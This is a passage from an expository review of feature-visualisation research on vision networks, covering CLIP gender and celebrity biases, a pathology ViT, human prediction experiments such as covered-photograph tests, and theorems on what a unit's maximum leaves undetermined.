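The images show relations between objects less reliably. The image for "A big dog chasing a small kitten" showed a big kitten chasing a small dog. This could be an accident of the optimisation, or CLIP may treat a prompt largely as a list of words. The second explanation fits separate experiments, cited by Kazemi and colleagues, in which shuffling a caption's words hardly changed CLIP's score.

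To study gender, they made 100 images for each of ten prompts that did not mention it and had another CLIP model classify them as showing a man or a woman:

| Prompt about | Images classified as a woman |
|---|---|
| A nurse, a kindergarten teacher or a midwife | 100 each |
| A firefighter or a construction worker | 1 each |
| A mechanic | 3 |
| A successful student | 2 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 4 |
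| A person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| A thief | 4 |

Prompts about thieves and low-paid workers gave almost the same result as those about successful students, so that result may not reflect an association between men and success. Men seem to be CLIP's default here, except in occupations it associates with women. When the prompt specified a gender, at least 98% of the images for each prompt matched it, so the second model could evidently recognise both genders. It might still share the first model's default where an image was ambiguous.

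Names of celebrities also gave very different results for women and men. Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged an average of 66 out of 100 images as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for five women, and 14 for four men. With a CLIP model of the same architecture trained on a different collection, LAION-2B, the averages were 17 for the women and 10.5 for the men. For one of the women, the words closest to her name in the original CLIP's output space included many sexual terms. That test used no generated images, so the optimiser cannot have introduced the association. Kazemi and colleagues caution that biases in inverted images may not appear when people use CLIP in other ways.

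Training data also affects how readable the images are. CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder gave much poorer images when trained on 12 or 15 million captioned pictures than when trained on 400 million. A poor image from a ResNet is therefore not always due to the architecture.

### Tissue and tumours in a pathology ViT

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied feature visualisation to UNI, a 24-layer ViT for microscope images of stained tissue, in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*. They froze its weights and trained a linear classifier on top, once for nine types of tissue from the bowel and again for several sets of cancers. They made each class image by maximising the class's logit over 8,192 steps, using a Fourier parameterisation.

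Many of the results resembled textbook descriptions. Fat appeared as large empty bubbles with thin walls, lymphocytes as densely packed small nuclei, and bowel tumours as crowded, irregular glands. Images for cancers of the colon, lung and prostate showed similar glands, which is plausible because these cancers arise from gland-forming tissue.

The researchers also made activation atlases, which show the range of a layer's activations instead of the extreme for one class. They recorded the activations of all training patches at layer 14, arranged them on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and divided the plane into a grid. They averaged the activations in each cell and optimised an image to reproduce that average. Across the 24 layers, the images gained detail, and tissue types became easier to distinguish.

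Four pathologists labelled real images, class images and atlas images independently. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement beyond chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is the observed share of agreeing pairs of labels and $P_e$ the share expected by chance. If 80% of the pairs agree and chance would produce 20%, $\kappa$ is 0.75.

| Images | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Real tissue, nine types | 0.75 |
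| Class images, nine types | 0.31 |
| Atlas, nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Atlas, five cancers, with adenocarcinomas as one group | 0.82 |
| Atlas, five cancers, all separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas, eleven cancers, with adenocarcinomas as one group | 0.37 |
| Atlas, eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

Gustav and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of the images reflects real similarities between tissues rather than an artefact of visualisation. The pathologists did often confuse the class images of smooth muscle with those of connective tissue around tumours, and both tissues stain pink and contain elongated cells. But the conclusion is too strong for the class images, because agreement fell from 0.75 to 0.31 between the first two rows of the table, even though both rows cover the same nine tissue types. The class images must therefore have lost something that the pathologists need.

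The network itself correctly classified 92% of the tissue patches and 86% of the patches from eleven cancers. Either the images leave out patterns that it uses, or they contain patterns that pathologists do not recognise. For the atlases, another possible reason is that some differences between cancers form only after layer 14.

### Recurring flaws

Repeated fragments are the most common flaw, especially with MACO and the Fourier method. Some repetition is harmless, but the ResNet-50 predictions recorded by Görgün and colleagues suggest that the images also contain misleading patterns. For MACO's image of a tiger, the network gave "tiger" a probability of 57.5% and "apiary" 16.2%. It classified MACO's image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. Dense, repetitive texture may explain both the "apiary" and "coral reef" predictions.

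VITAL's images are less repetitive, but parts are often in the wrong place. A vacuum cleaner from ResNet-50 was hard to make out, and a husky from ViT-L/32 had an unrealistic structure. Since VITAL's loss does not depend on position, a misplaced leg does not show that the network ignores the arrangement of legs. The big kitten and small dog from CLIP are better evidence of a weakness in the model, because experiments without generated images point to a similar one.

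Colour is often unreliable too. DeepInversion's image of a dog from ResNet-50 has large blue and yellow areas. The colours in Ghiasi and colleagues' ViT images are also unreliable because their method uses ColorShift. VITAL's fur-colour channels in ResNet-50 are more credible because the method fits its images to real patches with natural colours. Recolouring the dogs in those patches and measuring the channels again would show whether colour affects their activations.

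## Whether the images help people predict the network

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict how it will react to a new image. This is harder than describing the unit's visualisation, which may clearly show a dog's ear even though the unit responds only to the colour of the fur. Since 2020, several groups have therefore asked people to make such predictions.

### Choosing between two photographs

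The standard test comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and must choose which one activates the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

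The units were channels of GoogLeNet. The reference images were either optimised images made with the 2017 recipe or dataset examples, which are ordinary photographs. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with dataset examples. They were also more confident with dataset examples, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images they did little better than chance, so the optimised images were informative, but less so than dataset examples.

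In a second experiment with 23 people, those familiar with convolutional networks did no better than the others. Choosing channels by hand for their clear visualisations raised scores slightly, but not significantly. Publications often show just one optimised image per unit. When people saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for dataset examples.

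Dataset examples have an advantage in this test because they come from the same collection as the two new photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, most of its dataset examples show birds, and the correct answer probably does too. A participant can then choose the photograph with a bird without working out that the unit responds to feathers.

### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters argue that optimised images isolate what causes a unit to respond, whereas photographs mix the cause with whatever accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. The square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little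 as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the channel more. Because both copies show the same subject, such as a bird, participants could not choose correctly just by recognising it.

In all, 323 people took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the main comparison had 50 people in each of five groups. The table sets their results beside those of the earlier test:

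| Reference images | Two photographs (2020) | Two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Dataset examples | 92% | 66–67% |
| Five dataset examples and four optimised images | – | 66–67% |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for one patch | – | 66–67% |

The dataset examples no longer had an advantage, but neither did the optimised images. All four kinds of reference image improved accuracy by only about seven points. Simple rules that ignore the channel did almost as well. Always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied area gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy that shows more of the main object.

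Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness cannot explain the low scores. The test may be too coarse, because a square of that size covers about a sixth of a 224-pixel-wide image and can hide several features at once. People tended to do better when the activations of the two copies differed more. Accuracy was close to chance or just above it for most channels and high for a few.

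### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the test with two photographs to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. One might expect larger networks to be easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need to pack several features into one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The researchers collected answers from more than 1,900 people on 767 randomly chosen units.

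They found no such gain. With dataset examples, people scored about 80% on every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. ConvNeXt and the ViT did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Training on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled ones did not help either.

Optimised images helped people less than dataset examples did for every network on which the researchers tested both. They also tended to help less for networks that classify more accurately. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an exception. Its optimised images helped people significantly more than those of any other network except GoogLeNet, which agrees with the clear pictures that Engstrom and colleagues obtained. Dataset examples were still far more useful for this network.

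The study contains no optimised images from ViTs. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected the recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues because they thought its strong noise in effect turns the optimisation into a random search. That overstates the problem, since the optimiser still follows a gradient averaged over noisy copies. But they did find that the images became unintelligible with less noise. For the convolutional networks they used the 2017 recipe, adjusted to each unit, so their results do not cover MACO or VITAL.

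They also made the task slightly harder for a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50 by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones a little further from the ends of the range, around the 99th percentile on the high side. Accuracy dropped sharply with dataset examples and fell almost to chance with optimised images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others. The optimised images evidently helped people predict responses at the very top of the range but were almost no help just below it.

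### Elimination and automatic scores

The test also has a flaw that affects comparisons between networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that participants can find the answer by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn, the photograph without corn is probably the right choice, whatever the unit responds to. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Accuracy should then have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

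In the 2023 comparison, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, because the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the ViT about 26. But the ResNet-50 also had less room for improvement, with 40 points between its baseline and a perfect score, compared with about 46 for the ViT. Both scores are about 57% of the way from baseline to perfect, so the corrected scores give little reason to rank either network above the other.

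Tests with people are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the judgement. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an "in-silico" version of such experiments. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents a score for single units that is computed without human answers but correlates well with existing ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, mentions a further experiment with people that confirmed the score's predictions.

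According to Colin and colleagues, this score replaces human judgement with a measure of how similar images look, and most of the differences in score between networks come from a minority of very obscure units. Researchers can use it to sort a network's units by how consistent their images are, but finding out whether a given optimised image would help a person still requires testing it on people.

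### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Some participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, and others described the feature in their own words. The features came from SAEs trained on the last layers of six ViTs, two of them supervised (trained on labelled ImageNet photographs). For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine dataset examples, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

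In the table, a location score of 50 corresponds to clicking on a spot with average activation, and 100 to the strongest spot. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were. Participants rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

| Network | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
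| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of the supervised ViT-B best. The four newer models, which are of similar size but learned from captions or without labels, all scored lower. DINOv2 had the lowest location score, yet people were most confident about its features, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor guide to whether they do.

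The networks that classified ImageNet more accurately were not easier to understand. Accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.48 with the location score, but six networks are too few to distinguish this from chance. How concentrated a network's features are in the image was a much stronger predictor, with a correlation of 0.91. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this relation among individual neurons and channels and found nothing reliable. The two results may both be right, because the 0.91 correlation is based on averages over SAE features.

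Every participant saw the MACO image together with the photographs and heatmaps, so the scores measure how well people understood the features with all three and can't isolate what the MACO image added. Repeating the experiment without the MACO image would show its contribution for current ViTs.

### Recognising a class or predicting a unit

Fel and colleagues isolated the contribution of MACO using covered photographs. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who had done significantly worse than chance, which left 174. One group saw images from the Fourier method, one saw MACO images with the transparency map, one saw MACO images without it, and a control group saw no visualisations. Everyone answered 57 questions, which covered 19 ImageNet classes in each of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT.

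The researchers had to change the position of the second square. When they placed it as in the 2021 study, it often landed on the background, and in a pilot study with 42 people, even the control group, which saw no visualisations, chose correctly 83% of the time. In the main study, they placed the second square over another object or a different part of the same object.

They report the results as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The last column of the table translates these into percentages for an assumed control group that is right 60% of the time:

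| Images shown | Log-odds above no images | Accuracy if the control group scored 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with transparency map | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without transparency map | 0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than either the Fourier method or no images. The Fourier method was not significantly better than no images, although a small benefit is possible. The transparency map did not help.

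The ViT was the hardest network to predict. The log-odds of a correct answer were 0.49 lower than for ResNet-50, which would lower a score of 75% to about 65%, and 0.35 lower than for VGG16. But these averages include the people who saw no visualisations. Fel and colleagues tried a statistical model that let the benefit of the images differ between networks, and it fit the data no better than a model with the same benefit for all three. The questions about the ViT may have been harder. The study therefore doesn't show that MACO's images of the ViT were less helpful than those of the other networks.

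All 19 units in this study were class logits. A participant who recognises a llama in the visualisation will look for the copy in which the llama is easier to see, and will usually be right. They need not have learned anything about this particular network, because almost any good classifier depends on the llama. The word "llama" might have helped as much as the picture. The study had no group that saw only class names, which would have tested this, and no group that saw dataset examples, which would have shown whether MACO is better than photographs.

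Görgün and colleagues tested recognition more directly. Their study of VITAL had 58 participants and three tasks:

1. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well an image matched the name of its class.
2. They rated how well the image for an inner neuron matched the patches of photographs that activate it most.
3. They described a class image in their own words, and a text encoder measured how close the description was to the class name.

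VITAL did better than the other methods in all three tasks. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs, and its weakest 5% of descriptions began at about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others. This is good evidence that people recognise the classes in VITAL's images, because the task included no hints about the answer.

The second task is less convincing. VITAL constructs its image so that the network's activations match those for the top patches, and participants then judged whether the image resembled such patches. A high rating shows that the method achieved its aim, but not that the participant knows which part of the patches excites the neuron. None of the three tasks required participants to make a prediction.

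A second study by the same group does, with 42 people and covered photographs. It used four class units and nine inner neurons of a ResNet-50:

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| Fourier | 90.48% | 87.30% |

The methods rank in the same order as in the other results, but the differences are small. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 42 answers per method for the classes, so MACO's result would mean three mistakes. For the inner neurons there were probably 126, of which six were wrong with VITAL and 14 with MACO. Chance could explain that gap, but only barely. The study also had no group without visualisations. In the pilot study by Fel and colleagues, people without any images scored 83%, so a score of around 90% is weak evidence of how much the images helped.

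### Different paths through GoogLeNet

Even an image that leads people to the right answer may activate its unit in an unusual way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this on GoogLeNet. They used the 2017 recipe to make images for the class units, then ran both these images and photographs through the network. If the image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

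At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. Write $s_{\text{same}}$ for its average over pairs of photographs from the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for pairs from different classes, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ for pairs of an optimised image and a photograph of its class. The similarity on their scale is

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

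A value of 1 means that an optimised image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. The value stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The low values in the middle layers support this, since Olah and colleagues describe those layers as responding to parts of objects, which a good image of a cat should contain. But the scale may exaggerate the difference. Photographs of cats and aeroplanes are similar in their ordinary lighting, textures and backgrounds. An optimised image lacks all of these, so it could activate every cat-specific channel and still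 score near 0. Comparing only the channels that distinguish cats from other classes would avoid this problem.

The published check covers one network and one method. VITAL would probably do better, but its loss already compares activations in several layers, which would partly guarantee that result. Geirhos and colleagues regard passing the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a method that passes could still produce misleading images.

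### What a maximum leaves open

The same paper proves that better optimisation alone cannot make the method reliable. Let $f$ be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for images whose $d$ colour values also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose someone receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, together with those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and may use any rule $D$ to give a prediction $D(x)$ of the activation for every other image $x$.

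One rule is always available, which is to predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ every time. It is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule and every function $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind, with the same two images and the same two activations, for which

$$\max_x \, |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

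This holds for arbitrary functions, for neural networks in general and for networks trained by minimising an error on data. It also holds for piecewise linear functions and increasing functions. A second theorem shows that for these functions we cannot even be sure whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A visualisation shows everything that raises a unit's activation, but not how much each part contributes. Suppose one unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But for an image with a white first pixel and a black second one, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. People face the same problem with the covered photographs, where they have to judge which of two parts matters more.

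How much this says about real use depends on four assumptions:

- The person receives the true maximum and minimum. This is generous, because an optimiser usually finds only a local maximum.
- They receive nothing else. The theorem leaves out dataset examples, several different images for one unit, the network's weights, and any experiment on the network.
- The error that counts is the largest over all possible images, including static. A rule that works for almost every photograph can still fail.
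- Every function of the given kind counts, however rarely training on real photographs would produce it.

The theorem therefore rules out only a guarantee, so people can still succeed in practice, as with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. Their participants also only had to compare photographs from the two ends of the range, where knowing the extremes helps most. Guarantees exist for very simple units, such as a linear function of a single number. If the activation is known to change slowly between similar images, one can at least tell which extreme it is closer to.

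The theorems concern networks that nobody has tampered with, but someone can also alter a network so that its visualisations are misleading while its responses to photographs barely change.

### Images as a source of hypotheses

People who use feature visualisation have rarely claimed that it is enough on its own. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Fel and colleagues recommend optimised images as a supplement to other methods. Geirhos and colleagues, despite their criticism, call the images useful for exploration. They advise against using the images to confirm a hypothesis and recommend always adding dataset examples, although those examples can be manipulated too.

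In the dumbbell example, the arms in the optimised image suggest that arms raise the "dumbbell" logit. Photographs can then show whether dumbbells and arms usually occur together, which would explain how the network learned the association. Neither kind of picture establishes that arms raise the logit, but a researcher can settle this by removing only the arms from photographs of dumbbells and measuring how far the logit falls. The same kind of test distinguishes the two units in the two-pixel example, because blackening the first pixel of a white image lowers one activation by 0.9 and the other by 0.1.

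This is a reasonable defence, but the experiments with people offer little direct support for it. In the 2021 study, the group that saw five dataset examples and four optimised images did no better than the groups that saw only one kind of image. But participants had to answer immediately and could not test their own ideas. A fairer experiment would give two groups of researchers the same photographs, add optimised images for one group, and let both propose explanations for a set of units. Interventions would then show which group proposed more correct explanations, and how many of those the photographs alone would have suggested.
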